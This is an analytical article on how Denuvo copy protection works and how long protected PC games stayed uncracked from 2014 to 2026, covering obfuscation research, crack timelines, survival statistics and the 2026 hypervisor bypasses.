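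Denuvo also decrypts some code just before the game needs it and removes or re-encrypts it afterwards, according to SecurityLab. A copy of the game's memory taken at any one moment therefore contains only part of the program, and the cracker has to copy each part while it is decrypted.

#### Code virtualization

The most laborious obstacle is probably code virtualization, which translates parts of the game's code into instructions for a processor that doesn't exist. The protection also adds an interpreter, a small program that reads these instructions and carries them out on the real processor.

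Take this line from a game, which runs when an enemy hits the player:

`health = health - 2 * damage`

A compiler normally turns it into a handful of standard instructions, and an analyst's tools can translate them back into something very close to the original line. A virtualizing protector might store it as ten bytes instead:

`A3 01 A3 02 5E 02 17 C0 88 01`

No ordinary tool can read these, because their meaning exists only in the interpreter. In this invented language, they mean the following:

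| Bytes | Meaning | Working values, if health is 100 and damage is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| A3 01 | fetch variable 1 (health) | 100 |
| A3 02 | fetch variable 2 (damage) | 100, 15 |
| 5E 02 | add the number 2 to the list | 100, 15, 2 |
| 17 | multiply the last two values | 100, 30 |
| C0 | subtract the last value from the one before | 70 |
| 88 01 | store the result in variable 1 | none |

To understand the line, the analyst first has to produce this table by studying the interpreter, finding the code that handles each instruction and working out what it does. The protector will have obfuscated that code too. Once the table is complete, the analyst can write a tool that translates the rest of the virtualized code.

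The vendor can then change the language. In the next game, the same line might read `09 07 09 04 09 04 62 D1 30 07`, which uses new codes and variable numbers and adds damage to itself instead of multiplying it by two. The old translation tool doesn't work on it. SecurityLab reports that the virtual instructions can change with a new game or a new build of Denuvo, so crackers have to repeat much of their work, and a single update can make months of it worthless.

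This works because a program can quickly generate a new instruction set for the vendor, but a person has to decipher it, which takes longer. Crackers can still reuse their general experience, such as a sense of how these interpreters tend to look, and any tools that don't depend on the details of the instruction set. An attack that ignores those details would avoid the work of deciphering them, and in 2026 crackers found one, the hypervisor bypass.

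#### Layers

Vendors combine these techniques because each one makes up for a weakness in another. A checksum is easy to remove once found, so vendors hide it with obfuscation. An analyst can often work out what obfuscated code does by running it and watching it, so vendors add other code that checks for debuggers and tries to interfere with them.

Publishers can also layer one protection product over another. In 2017, the cracker Voksi claimed that Ubisoft had done this in *Assassin's Creed Origins* by adding VMProtect, a commercial tool that virtualizes code, on top of Denuvo. A cracker may then have to figure out one product's custom virtual processor to reach the code the other protects.

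Adding layers of protection doesn't always add delay, since some techniques interfere with each other and all of them use processor time. *Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications* (Canavese, Regano and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of protections as a game between two players. Its prototype proposes a combination, and a simulated attacker spends effort on whichever line of attack weakens it most. The prototype then selects the combination that holds up best without slowing the software beyond a set limit. It estimates each combination's strength from formulas and expert judgement, so it can rank protections but can't predict how many weeks one will last.

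### A small supply of crackers

Protection that takes a skilled person three weeks to break may last much longer, because that person first has to find the time. Dodd expected some of the delay in *Spyro* to come from this. He wanted to reduce the number of people who could crack the game, and to make the work so tedious that those who could might not have the time. He wrote that for most crackers it was a hobby: "If they get bored, they may well give up."

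He also pointed out that each well-protected game helps other developers, because the weeks crackers spend on it delay their work on other games.

Suppose a single cracker needs three weeks for each protected game and publishers release one every two weeks. After a year, the cracker has finished 17 of the 26 games, leaving nine. If the cracker takes them in order of release, the next new game will stay uncracked for about 30 weeks. With a second cracker of equal skill, no queue would form and every game would be cracked in about three weeks, so the same software delays a crack ten times longer when only one person is working on it. The example is invented but plausible for Denuvo, which apparently had only two people actively working against it for several years.

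Crackers can skip ahead to the most famous release, and Dodd suspected that *Spyro* was too prominent to benefit much from the backlog of games waiting to be cracked. A game few people are waiting for may stay uncracked for a long time, but it also has fewer sales to lose to piracy.

Difficulty also attracts crackers. "It's a challenge, and therefore fun," Dodd wrote, and the longer a game goes uncracked, the more prestige there is in being first. Paradox, the group that finally broke *Spyro*, thanked the "Sony coders" for such interesting protection. A vendor that boasts about its software presumably adds to the attraction.

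Dodd's two observations are compatible if one kind of difficulty attracts people and another drives them away. Working out a clever scheme for the first time is a puzzle, but deciphering the fifteenth version of an invented instruction set, or replaying a whole game to look for missing gems, is mostly drudgery. If so, protection that repeats small variations would work better than protection that depends on one ingenious trick. However, the evidence on both sides is anecdotal, and groups like Paradox had rivals to beat, which can make drudgery worthwhile.

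### Experiments on attackers

Researchers have tried to measure how much protection slows people down. The largest set of experiments is reported in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency of source code obfuscation techniques* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013). In it, 74 students at four universities, from undergraduates to doctoral students, attacked two small Java programs, a car-racing game and a chat client. Each had a little over 1,000 lines of code.

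For some tasks, the students only had to understand the program, for instance by finding the code that counts a car's laps. For others, they had to change it so that the car never ran out of fuel or could take a shortcut through the middle of the track. Each student worked on both programs, with a different form of the code for each.

Ceccato and colleagues tested two forms of obfuscation. Identifier renaming replaces meaningful names in the code, such as "fuel", with random ones. Opaque predicates are conditions that always turn out the same way, though this is hard to see from reading the code. Each one adds a branch that never runs and contains junk, and the added code roughly tripled the length of the programs.

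The table gives the average number of minutes students needed in the three experiments that compared obfuscated code with clear code.

| Students | Obfuscation | Task | Clear code | Obfuscated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master's, Trento | renaming | understand | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| Master's, Trento | renaming | change | 11.4 | 14.8 (not significant) |
| Doctoral, Turin | renaming | understand | 4.8 | 12.5 |
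| Doctoral, Turin | renaming | change | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Master's, Sannio | false branches | understand | 4.2 | 5.2 (not significant) |
| Master's, Sannio | false branches | change | 5.6 | 8.6 |

Renaming made the code take about two and a half times as long to understand. The false branches, although far more sophisticated, made changes take roughly 50% longer and had no clear effect on understanding. Students could see which branches never executed by running the program, and they only needed to find the right place in the code, not understand all of it. Meaningful names had been their best guide to that place.

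These averages leave out everyone who failed, so they understate the effect of renaming. In Turin, students completed 33 of 38 change tasks on clear code but only 24 of 40 on renamed code. In Trento, the figures were 15 of 18 and 8 of 20.

For copy protection, the fastest attacker matters more than the average one, because everyone can use one person's crack. Ceccato and colleagues therefore also compared the best times. In one task at Trento, the best time was 1 minute on clear code and 25 minutes on renamed code. But among the doctoral students in Turin, the best time was longer on renamed code in only four of the eight tasks, and in the other four it was the same or a minute or two shorter. Each best time comes from a single person, so chance plays a large part. Still, an obfuscation that doubles the average time may barely delay the first crack.

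Students understood clear code more efficiently in their second session than in their first, but practice hardly helped them with obfuscated code. This result fits what vendors say about changing their software between versions.

A smaller experiment found a larger effect. Viticchié, Regano and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, tested a method that merges several variables into one. For example, 3 and 5 become 21,474,836,483, which is 3 + 5 × 2³². Fifteen students attacked two lottery programs written in C, and the analysis excluded one student because of implausible times.

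Finding the winning numbers hidden in the simpler program took an average of 6.5 minutes on clear code and 56 on obfuscated code. Making the other program draw only low numbers took 30 minutes on clear code and 95 on obfuscated code. Overall, the obfuscation cut the number of successful attacks per unit of time to about a sixth.

The 95-minute figure is hard to interpret because it includes failed attempts. Only one of the seven students who tried that version succeeded, and each session lasted about 105 minutes, so most of the students may have run out of time. If they did, the experiment doesn't show how long a successful attack would have taken. Viticchié and colleagues also found no significant difference in success rates, but with so few students they could have detected only a very large one.

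Multiplying a game's expected time to crack by six, or by two and a half, would be a mistake. The students were new to this kind of attack and had source code, which in the Java experiments came from decompiling the program. Crackers start from a finished commercial game, usually with far more experience and far better tools. The experiments also tested one technique at a time, while commercial products combine many.

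### What professionals do

The European research project ASPIRE, which ran from 2013 to 2016, gave researchers access to professional attackers. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2017) analyses reports from security testers who had attacked three protected applications supplied by Nagravision, SafeNet and Gemalto. The testers had to defeat the copy protection in a media player, forge a licence key and log in to a password system without valid credentials. Seven researchers annotated the reports independently, then agreed on a common description of how the testers worked.

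The testers considered it difficult and laborious to undo a protection, for instance by turning obfuscated code back into readable code. They preferred to leave the protection in place and interfere with the running program until it did what they wanted. They kept estimating how much effort each approach would take, and often dropped one that was likely to work because it would take too much. Ceccato and colleagues concluded that the effort an attacker expects can matter more than a protection's theoretical strength, so even a weak technique like renaming is worth adding.

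This suggests that blocking one method of attack mainly leads attackers to use the next easiest. *Spyro* was probably cracked that way, and a vendor gains little by strengthening its virtual machine if crackers can avoid it.

The testers didn't report how long each activity took, so the study can't quantify the delay. The testers' motives also differ from a cracker's. A professional tester stops when the work costs more than it is worth to the client. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes the aim of software protection in economic terms, as delaying attackers and reducing the return they expect, but someone who cracks games for status expects no money.

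### Why nobody can rate the protection in advance

A publisher choosing protection can't learn from existing research how many weeks it will last. De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, examined 571 papers on obfuscation and its analysis, published up to 2022, and recorded how each tested its claims. Only 20 included experiments with people.

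Many of the other papers measured a protection's overhead, such as lost speed, but far fewer measured how well it resists attack. Test programs were often too simple to resemble real software. Too many papers tried only one method of analysis or none, although real attackers look for whichever method works. Researchers seldom tested protections in combination. Only seven papers presented a new technique and also examined how the other side might respond to it.

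The survey also found a gap between academic and commercial tools. De Sutter and colleagues describe some commercial products, including Irdeto's, as unavailable to most, if not all, researchers. Basile and colleagues add that the industry relies heavily on secrecy about its methods and has no generally accepted way to evaluate them. The public test of Denuvo's strength is therefore how long games stay uncracked, which depends on the crackers as well as the software.

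### Language models and the delay

The students and professionals in these experiments worked before language models could explain and write code well. These models might save an attacker time on the tasks that slowed the students down. Renaming worked because it removed names the students used to decide where to look, and a model that suggests plausible names based on what the code does would restore some of that help. Models could also write the small custom tools that the ASPIRE testers sometimes had to build themselves.

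Other parts of the work may be harder to shorten. A model would have to work out the invented instruction set before it could make sense of virtualized code, and a plausible but wrong guess about one instruction could mislead the cracker for days. A finished crack also has to be tested through hours of play, because some faults appear only after that long. Only a comparison of skilled people working with and without a model could establish how much time it saves on a whole commercial game.

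Even a moderate saving in work per game could greatly shorten the time games stay uncracked, because they wait in a queue. If a model halved the lone cracker's work in the earlier example to a week and a half per game, the cracker would keep up with new releases from the start, and each game would stay uncracked for a week and a half instead of about 30 weeks. A model that let a few more people crack games at the old speed would also prevent the queue.

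Vendors can use automation too. Canavese and colleagues built their prototype partly because too few experts are available to protect all the software that needs it, and because each new version should have a different mix of protections. If vendors can produce these mixes faster than crackers can analyse them, protection could last as long as before. But a game already on sale keeps its old protection until the publisher releases an update.

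## How long protected games lasted, up to 2025

Since nobody can rate copy protection in advance, a publisher has to judge it by how long earlier games stayed uncracked. Games without strong protection were often cracked on or before the day they went on sale. In 2008 the group Reloaded released a cracked copy of *Spore*, which used SecuROM, four days before the game went on sale. In May 2014 it released a cracked copy of *Watch Dogs* a day early.

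### The record

The table counts days from a game's official release. A minus sign means the crack or bypass came before release, and an empty cell means only that there is no reliable date. Many of the dates up to spring 2019 come from Codex Gamicus, a games wiki that lists Denuvo releases and their cracks. Most of the counts for late 2018 and 2019 come from PC Gamer's *Denuvo DRM cracks seem to be happening faster and faster* (2019), which took them from CrackWatch, a Reddit community that tracks cracks.

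| Released | Game | Protection | Days to bypass | Days to crack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2005 | Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory | StarForce | | 424 |
| September 2008 | Spore | SecuROM | | −4 |
| October 2014 | Lords of the Fallen | Denuvo | | 272 |
| November 2014 | Dragon Age: Inquisition | Denuvo | | 14 to 30 |
| December 2015 | Just Cause 3 | Denuvo | about 250 | 455 |
| January 2016 | Rise of the Tomb Raider | Denuvo | about 190 | 193 |
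| March 2016 | Hitman | Denuvo | | 369 |
| May 2016 | Doom | Denuvo | about 85 | about 117 |
| July 2016 | Inside | Denuvo | about 31 | about 42 |
| November 2016 | Dishonored 2 | Denuvo | about 210 | |
| January 2017 | Resident Evil 7 | Denuvo | | 5 |
| May 2017 | Prey | Denuvo | | 8 |
| June 2017 | Tekken 7 | Denuvo | | 4 |
| September 2017 | Total War: Warhammer II; FIFA 18 | Denuvo | 0 to 1 | |
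| October 2017 | Shadow of War; South Park: The Fractured but Whole | Denuvo | 0 to 1 | |
| October 2017 | Assassin's Creed Origins | Denuvo and VMProtect | | about 100 |
| March 2018 | Final Fantasy XV | Denuvo | −3 or −4 | |
| September 2018 | Dragon Quest XI | Denuvo | | 13 |
| September 2018 | Shadow of the Tomb Raider | Denuvo | | 64 |
| September 2018 | FIFA 19 | Denuvo | | 63 |
| October 2018 | Assassin's Creed Odyssey | Denuvo | | 36 |
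| October 2018 | Soul Calibur VI | Denuvo | | 4 |
| November 2018 | Hitman 2 | Denuvo | | −3 |
| January 2019 | Resident Evil 2 | Denuvo | | 6 |
| February 2019 | Ace Combat 7 | Denuvo | | 13 |
| February 2019 | Far Cry New Dawn | Denuvo | | 6 |
| February 2019 | Metro Exodus | Denuvo | | 4 |
| February 2023 | Hogwarts Legacy | Denuvo | | 12 |
| May 2025 | Doom: The Dark Ages | Denuvo | | none by day 230 |
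| August 2025 | Mafia: The Old Country | Denuvo | | none by day 146 |

These figures are less exact than they look. Codex Gamicus often cites only one crack for a game, and it isn't always the first. For *Tekken 7* it lists two, one by the hacker Baldman four days after the game's release and one by the group CPY, dated only to before 9 September. Someone who saw only CPY's crack might think the protection lasted three months. The first crack can also be faulty, as with *Constructor*, where it was unstable and CPY replaced it eleven days later.

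Sources sometimes disagree about how long a game lasted. GamesIndustry.biz wrote in 2018 that *Rise of the Tomb Raider* was cracked within three weeks, but MCV and Kotaku's *The PC's Best Piracy Control Is Wavering* both gave 193 days in 2016, which matches the release and crack dates. Accounts of *Dragon Age: Inquisition* differ on whether 3DM released its crack after two weeks or nearly a month. 3DM announced on 1 December 2014, thirteen days after the game's release, that it had beaten Denuvo, and the crack seems to have followed later that month. The shorter figure is probably the time to the announcement.

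Reliable dates are much scarcer for professional software. Denuvo told MCV in 2016 that it also wanted to protect valuable business programs, but business software has no well-known equivalent of CrackWatch. It also tends to be updated many times, so it is unclear which release to count from.

### From months to hours, 2014 to 2017

Before Denuvo, the game that went uncracked longest was *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory*, which Ubisoft protected with StarForce, a Russian product that tied a game to its original disc. Reloaded cracked it on 26 May 2006, after 424 days. A 2009 interview about StarForce gives 422 days and calls this a world record for a big-budget game. Because it is a record, it is weak evidence of how long StarForce protected a typical game.

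The first games protected by Denuvo went uncracked for anywhere from a few weeks to nine months, and the cracking group 3DM kept cracking Denuvo games through 2015. Then Denuvo upgraded its software, and 3DM nearly gave up on *Just Cause 3*. The group suspended its work on single-player games in February 2016, eleven days after *Rise of the Tomb Raider* went on sale. Later that year, DSOGaming wrote that no other group had been able to crack Denuvo and that it did not expect anyone to find a way.

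Some of the longest delays in the table therefore fall in a period when the only group known to have cracked Denuvo had stopped trying. The new version was clearly harder to crack, but nobody can tell from the 193 days how long the game would have lasted if 3DM had kept trying.

The long delays ended in August 2016. Voksi's loophole opened *Doom*, *Just Cause 3* and several other games in the three days before it was closed. CPY then cracked *Rise of the Tomb Raider* by imitating the part of Denuvo that checks the licence and patching the remaining checks inside the game. CPY had to repeat that work for each title, so other games still had some time before they were cracked. In October, TorrentFreak still wrote that protected games did not appear on pirate sites in their first month.

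By the next January, CPY needed only five days to crack *Resident Evil 7*. Baldman cracked *Prey* after eight days, according to Kotaku Australia, and *Tekken 7* after four. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Denuvo's DRM Now Being Cracked Within Hours of Release*, reported that the better-known cracks that summer came four to nine days after release.

#### Forged licences

A different method reduced the delay from days to hours. In June 2017, a new group called Steampunks released a program that generated working licences for *Dishonored 2*. This was a bypass, although most people called these releases cracks.

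The method exploits Denuvo's activation process, which PCGamingWiki describes. If a game starts without a valid token, it computes a request code from the player's system and sends it to a server. The server returns a response code, which the game uses to write the token. Players whose PC is offline can often fetch the response code on another device. Anyone who works out how to produce the right response therefore doesn't need the server. The resulting token is correct, so all of Denuvo's checks pass, however well the vendor has hidden them.

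Steampunks reportedly wrapped its own licence generators in VMProtect. If so, the crackers were using code virtualization for the same purpose as the publishers.

PCGamesN's *Denuvo-protected games will continue to get cracked faster and faster* quoted Voksi as saying of cracking groups, "They do not crack Denuvo, they simply keygen it." He said groups could now get past the encryption and make a key generator for a game in about a day. They still had to repeat the work for each game, but a day was short enough to remove nearly all of the delay. *Total War: Warhammer II*, *FIFA 18*, *Shadow of War* and *South Park: The Fractured but Whole* were all cracked on their release day or the day after. Techdirt's *Multiple Titles Using Denuvo Cracked On Release Day* (2017) reported that Denuvo was being dropped from some games that had been due to use it.

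### Recovery and relapse, 2017 to 2019

*Assassin's Creed Origins*, released on 27 October with VMProtect wrapped around an updated Denuvo, took about 100 days to crack. This contradicted what the moderators of CrackWatch had predicted to PCGamesN only weeks earlier. They had said that crackers had figured Denuvo out, that small updates would delay them by only a few days, and that games would be cracked faster and faster unless the product changed fundamentally, which they didn't expect soon.

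TechPowerUp's *Denuvo Responds to 4.8 Bypass with Updated 5.0 Protection* reports that Denuvo had also quietly prepared its next version before CPY broke the old one. Voksi named it 5.0 instead of 4.9 because so much had changed. By the summer of 2018 he was cracking games that used recent versions, until Denuvo took legal action against him. Alienware Arena's *The latest version of Denuvo was cracked after just four days* says that the rate of cracks then "slowed down dramatically".

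Three big games released between mid-September and early October 2018 lasted 36 to 64 days before they were cracked. Counting from their release dates, all three were cracked within the same three weeks of November: *Assassin's Creed Odyssey* around the 10th, *Shadow of the Tomb Raider* around the 17th and *FIFA 19* around the 30th. Codex Gamicus credits CPY with all three cracks, and also with cracking *Hitman 2*, which came out that month and lasted a day.

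CPY probably needed some weeks to work out the current protection and could then apply what it had learned to one game after another. If so, how long a game lasted depended heavily on how soon after a Denuvo update it was released, and a game that came out two months after an update would have benefited very little. CPY may instead have been busy with something else until November. TorrentFreak's *Denuvo Cites Huge Losses For AAA Game Not Using Its Anti-Piracy Tech* (2018) reports that another group, CODEX, cracked *Dragon Quest XI* in 13 days and *Soul Calibur VI* in four during the same autumn, so at least one group could break the protection at the time.

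The two negative figures from 2018 have different causes. TechPowerUp reports that the protection on *Hitman 2* was defeated on 10 November, three days before the official launch but one day after buyers of the special edition could start playing. Nobody had to defeat the protection on *Final Fantasy XV*, because the shop Origin let buyers download the game's files early without encrypting them, and 3DM ran them using the program file from the demo.

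Publishers made similar mistakes in 2019. Bethesda sold *Rage 2* with Denuvo on Steam but without it on its own launcher, and someone uploaded an unprotected program file for *Devil May Cry 5*. PC Gamer counts both games as cracked on day zero. Both cases were complete failures for the publishers, but they don't show how strong Denuvo's code was, so the table leaves them out.

Even without these two, Denuvo did poorly in early 2019. Crackers broke three of the four January and February games in the table within a week, so the slower crack times of the previous autumn had lasted less than six months.

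#### A shorter promise

The period Denuvo said it needed to cover also shrank. In early 2016, it aimed for at least 60 days. In November 2018, according to TorrentFreak, its owner Irdeto called the first 14 days critical and claimed that up to 80 percent of a big game's sales come in that period, half of them in the first four days. Irdeto also stressed protecting the first day, when 12 percent of the pirate downloads in its own case study occurred.

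The case study covered an unnamed sports game without anti-tamper protection. Irdeto counted 355,664 illegal downloads in two weeks and put the potential loss at $21.3 million. That is $59.99 per download, which assumes that every pirate would otherwise have paid full price. The sales curve is more believable than the loss, but Irdeto published it when its protection often lasted only about two weeks. A publisher still needs to know how often Denuvo has lasted that long.

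### Counting the games nobody cracked

Averaging the table isn't enough to show how long protection lasted, because some games were still uncracked when the count was made and others lost their protection before anyone cracked it. Codex Gamicus lists three of the latter: *Titanfall 2*, whose publisher removed Denuvo after 154 days, *The Climb* (226 days) and *Homefront: The Revolution* (293 days). Statisticians call such observations censored, meaning that the protection lasted at least that long, but nobody knows how much longer it would have lasted.

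Leaving out censored games makes protection look worse than it is, because many of them went uncracked for a long time. Treating the day protection was removed as the day of a crack also underestimates the delay. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early. It includes each censored game for as long as it was observed, then drops it without counting it as cracked.

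Take five invented games. Crackers break three of them, in weeks 1, 5 and 20. Publishers remove the protection from the other two, still uncracked, in weeks 12 and 40. At each crack, the chance of surviving so far is multiplied by the share of the remaining games that survived that week:

| Week | Event | Games protected until then | Chance of lasting beyond this week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crack | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
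| 5 | crack | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 12 | removal | 3 | 60% |
| 20 | crack | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 40 | removal | 1 | 30% |

A removal leaves the estimate unchanged, but the next crack then lowers it by more because fewer games remain. The chance of lasting 12 weeks is 60 percent. The three cracked games lasted 8.7 weeks on average, so a publisher who saw only that average would conclude that protection normally fails before week 12.

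Treating the removals as cracks gives an average of 15.6 weeks. The survival estimate gives 19.2 weeks, which is the sum of the chances of still being protected in each of the first 40 weeks (1 + 4 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.3). With only five games, all these figures are very rough, and the standard error of the 60 percent figure is about 22 percentage points.

The method also assumes that games leaving the count would have faced the same risk of being cracked afterwards as those that stayed. The estimate is too optimistic if publishers remove protection because they expect a crack soon, and too pessimistic if they remove it from games that no cracker wants.

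Pirates had *Rage 2* on its first day, but nobody had to break Denuvo's protection to get it. A publisher should therefore count the game as lasting zero days, while someone assessing Denuvo's software should remove it from the count at day zero rather than treat it as a failure.

The averages on Irdeto's product page have the same problem. A customer can't interpret them without knowing how Irdeto treats games that nobody has cracked.

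### Denuvo's claim of 2017

Denuvo's chief executive, Reinhard Blaukovitsch, told PCGamesInsider.biz that more than 40 percent of the games Denuvo had protected since November 2016, "a bit more than half a year", were still uncracked. He said the others had lasted more than 50 days on average. The interview probably dates from the first days of June 2017, because he mentioned the crack of *Rime*, from about 1 June, but not that of *Tekken 7* on 6 June.

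The list on Codex Gamicus makes it possible to check him. It contains 31 Denuvo games released from November 2016 to the end of May 2017. At least 13 of them, or 42 percent, seem to have been uncracked at the start of June:

- Nobody had cracked six of them even by spring 2019.
- The wiki credits six more to Steampunks, whose first release came that June.
- *Dragon Quest Heroes II* lasted until October 2018.

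The true number may be higher, since some cracks on the wiki are undated. Blaukovitsch's claim therefore holds up. Of the 13 games, 12 had already been on sale for at least 12 weeks, so he wasn't inflating the figure with new releases.

All 13 of those games lasted 12 weeks, at least nine others did not, and the remaining nine on the list have no usable date. Roughly 42 to 71 percent of the games therefore lasted 12 weeks, in a period that most people remember for *Resident Evil 7* and *Rime*. Blaukovitsch's 50-day average for the cracked games made his product look worse than it was.

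His 40 percent figure was less reassuring for a publisher with a major release. It was soon out of date, because Steampunks had released most of its six cracks by the end of July. By spring 2019, only six of the 31 games, or 19 percent, were still uncracked. Crackers probably had little interest in most of these. Three were made for virtual-reality headsets, and the others were a golf simulator, a handball game and *For Honor*, which people mainly play online, so a crack would have been of limited use.

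### The long quiet, 2020 to 2025

After the poor results of 2019, Denuvo had its longest successful period. Tom's Hardware reports that most of its games stayed uncracked between 2020 and 2025, and the rest were usually cracked well after release. Apparently only Empress and later voices38 were working on cracking Denuvo, so the delays would have grown even if the software had stayed the same, though Irdeto could reasonably credit its engineers as well.

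Empress, who describes herself as a young Russian woman, worked for money as well as status. Her followers voted on which game she should crack next and paid for the work through donations, for which she typically asked $500 per game. She cracked *Anno 1800* and also *Mortal Kombat 11*, which PC Gamer had expected to stay uncracked because so much of it runs online. She seems to have stopped releasing cracks in 2023, and in late 2025 she announced her retirement, citing her health and disillusionment with the piracy scene.

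Public records rarely separate the wait for a cracker from the time spent cracking, but a few cases show roughly how the time divided. According to Codex Gamicus, Voksi cracked *Puyo Puyo Tetris* "in four days" in July 2018. The game had been on sale since February, so the four days must refer to his work, and the wait before it lasted more than four months.

Empress released her crack of *Hogwarts Legacy*, one of the most eagerly awaited games of 2023, 12 days after the game came out. Unless she had started on an earlier copy, the work took at most 12 days, though this game may have been unusually easy. PCGamingWiki lists 272 games that still have Denuvo, an average of more than 20 for each year since 2014. Someone who needed 12 days per game could have cracked about 30 a year and kept up with all of them. Empress cracked far fewer, so either most games took her much longer or she spent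 much of her time on other things.

*Football Manager 2019* and *The Quiet Man*, released within a day or so of each other in November 2018, were the first games to use version 5.2 of Denuvo. A group called FCKDRM cracked *Football Manager* in about four days, while Codex Gamicus still listed *The Quiet Man* as uncracked the following spring. Alienware Arena's explanation was that nobody wanted to play it, "even for free". Any difference in how carefully the publishers applied the protection is unlikely to account for a gap of several months.

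Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In September 2026, according to Notebookcheck, voices38 released cracks for five older games in about 24 hours, including *Mortal Kombat 1*, which had been on sale for almost three years. He may have spent weeks preparing them, but even 60 days of work on *Mortal Kombat 1* alone would be about 6 percent of the time it stayed uncracked.

The technology still deserves more than 6 percent of the credit. Far fewer people can defeat Denuvo than a basic licence check, so the protection is one reason there were so few crackers. Legal action like that against Voksi gave others a reason to stay away. The software may have delayed existing experts by only days or weeks while keeping most other people from becoming experts.

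The two sources of delay carry different risks for a publisher. An engineering advantage tends to wear away as crackers learn, but the vendor can see this and respond with a new version. A delay that depends on there being only one or two active crackers can end without warning when a new one arrives or a former one returns. Averages from a quiet period don't reflect this risk. Volckmann's sample covers both the same-day failures of 2017 and part of the quiet years, so his average loss doesn't describe either period.

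In December 2025, a collective called MKDev released a bypass for *Persona 5 Royal*, which had been on sale for more than three years, along with documentation of how it worked. This made it much easier for other people to start bypassing Denuvo, because they could adapt the method to new games without first learning to reverse-engineer Denuvo's code.

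## How one attack ended the delay for many games in 2026

The bypass for *Persona 5 Royal* can't have cost its publisher much, since the game was already old. But the method didn't depend on that game. Within three months, pirates were using it on a new release about an hour after the release came out.

This kind of attack is a class break, a single attack that defeats every product using the same protection. Denuvo had put much of its effort into making protected games differ from one another, so that a cracker had to repeat much of the work for each game. But all the games ran as ordinary Windows programs and could get information about the computer only through Windows and the processor.

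The 2026 bypasses exploit this with a hypervisor, a layer of software that sits between the hardware and the operating system. Hypervisors also have legitimate uses, such as running several operating systems on one computer. In a bypass, as TorrentFreak explains, the hypervisor intercepts some of Denuvo's instructions to the processor and returns false results. Denuvo's checks still run as designed, but the false results make them pass, so nobody has to decipher the virtualized code.

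A class break, or general bypass, takes more work to develop than a crack for one game, but far less work for each game after that. For example, a crack might take three weeks per game, while a general bypass might take six months to develop and then one day to adapt to each game.

| Games defeated | Total work on cracks | Total work on the bypass | Bypass work per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 days | 181 days | 181 days |
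| 10 | 210 days | 190 days | 19 days |
| 100 | 2,100 days | 280 days | 2.8 days |

These numbers are invented, but TorrentFreak describes a similar contrast: some cracks take months of work, while a bypass appears within hours. A publisher about to release a game is in an even worse position than the table suggests, because the six months of developing the attack are already over and only the day of adapting it still delays the pirates. More people can adapt the attack than can crack a game, so the queue that kept many Denuvo games uncracked for years also disappears.

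The real bypasses weren't completely general, because someone still had to prepare a release for each title. The group DenuvOwO had released more than 60 by late September 2026, according to *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026). That is at least six a month since the first demonstration. Steampunks had come close to a class break in 2017 with its forged licences, when each game took about a day.

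A class break also makes failures happen together. Suppose a publisher is preparing ten protected games, each with a one-in-four chance of an early crack. If the cracks are independent, the chance that all ten games are cracked early is about one in a million. A 5 percent chance of a class break that year raises that chance to 5 percent, while the average risk per game rises only from 25 to about 29 percent. A publisher that looks only at average results from past years would hardly notice the danger. Developers of AI models would face the same problem if all their customers' machines relied on one protective design.

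### From one old game to new releases

*Borderlands 4* was the first notable game that other people bypassed with MKDev's method, according to Tom's Hardware. Capcom's *Resident Evil Requiem* followed on 27 February 2026, about an hour after its release. Pirates also had *Crimson Desert* on its release day, and TorrentFreak lists *Life is Strange: Reunion* as another game bypassed on release day. Pirates also bypassed older games that had long stayed protected, such as *Assassin's Creed Shadows*.

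In April a bypass for another Capcom game, *Pragmata*, appeared the day before the game's official release. DSOGaming considered this a much bigger blow to Denuvo than a bypass of a game already on sale. The timing may reflect how Capcom or a shop handled early copies as much as any weakness in Denuvo, because adapting a bypass to a game requires the game's files.

At the end of that month, several outlets reported that pirates had cracked or bypassed every single-player Denuvo game except virtual-reality (VR) games. The claim came from FitGirl, who distributes compressed copies of pirated games and called Denuvo "fully useless". Fontana (2026) attributes the report to IGN, which relayed the claim. Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* also cites the CrackWatch community's list, which apparently showed a crack or bypass for every game except a small group of VR titles. DenuvOwO was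 reportedly looking for working copies of the VR games.

None of these reports describes an independent test. FitGirl knows pirate releases better than most journalists, but also benefits if people think every game is available. In this claim, a bypass that runs badly on many computers counts the same as a finished crack. The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Now Been Bypassed on Every Non-VR PC Game* reported that pirates had declared "total victory", though for many of the games they had only a bypass.

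The claim is probably still close to the truth. Irdeto had already acknowledged the bypasses when it told TorrentFreak that it was preparing new versions for the affected games. In July, hackers released a Linux version of the method that reportedly worked with 173 of the 272 games still using Denuvo, far more than a few famous releases. The remaining hundred or so may include games that nobody had tried on Linux, and some may already have had a crack.

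### Two times to crack

Pirates could play *Resident Evil Requiem* within about an hour using a bypass, but a crack took just over a month according to Outlook Respawn, or one and a half months according to DSOGaming. For 2026, the table therefore needs separate columns for the time to the first bypass and the time to the first crack. An empty cell means only that there is no reliable date.

| Game | Official release | Time to bypass | Time to crack |
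|---|---|---|---|
| Doom: The Dark Ages | May 2025 | | about ten months |
| Mafia: The Old Country | August 2025 | | almost a year |
| Resident Evil Requiem | 27 February 2026 | about an hour | five to seven weeks |
| Crimson Desert | March 2026 | same day | |
| Pragmata | April 2026 | one day before release | under five months |
| Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight | 22 May 2026 | | same day |
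| Star Wars: Galactic Racer | 6 October 2026 | over three weeks | at least 26 days |
| Phantom Blade Zero | autumn 2026 | | under a month |

Voices38 made most, perhaps all, of these cracks. His crack of *Hogwarts Legacy* is not in the table. DSOGaming says the game took more than three years to crack, but Empress had cracked it within 12 days of its release in 2023, so voices38 was presumably working on a later version.

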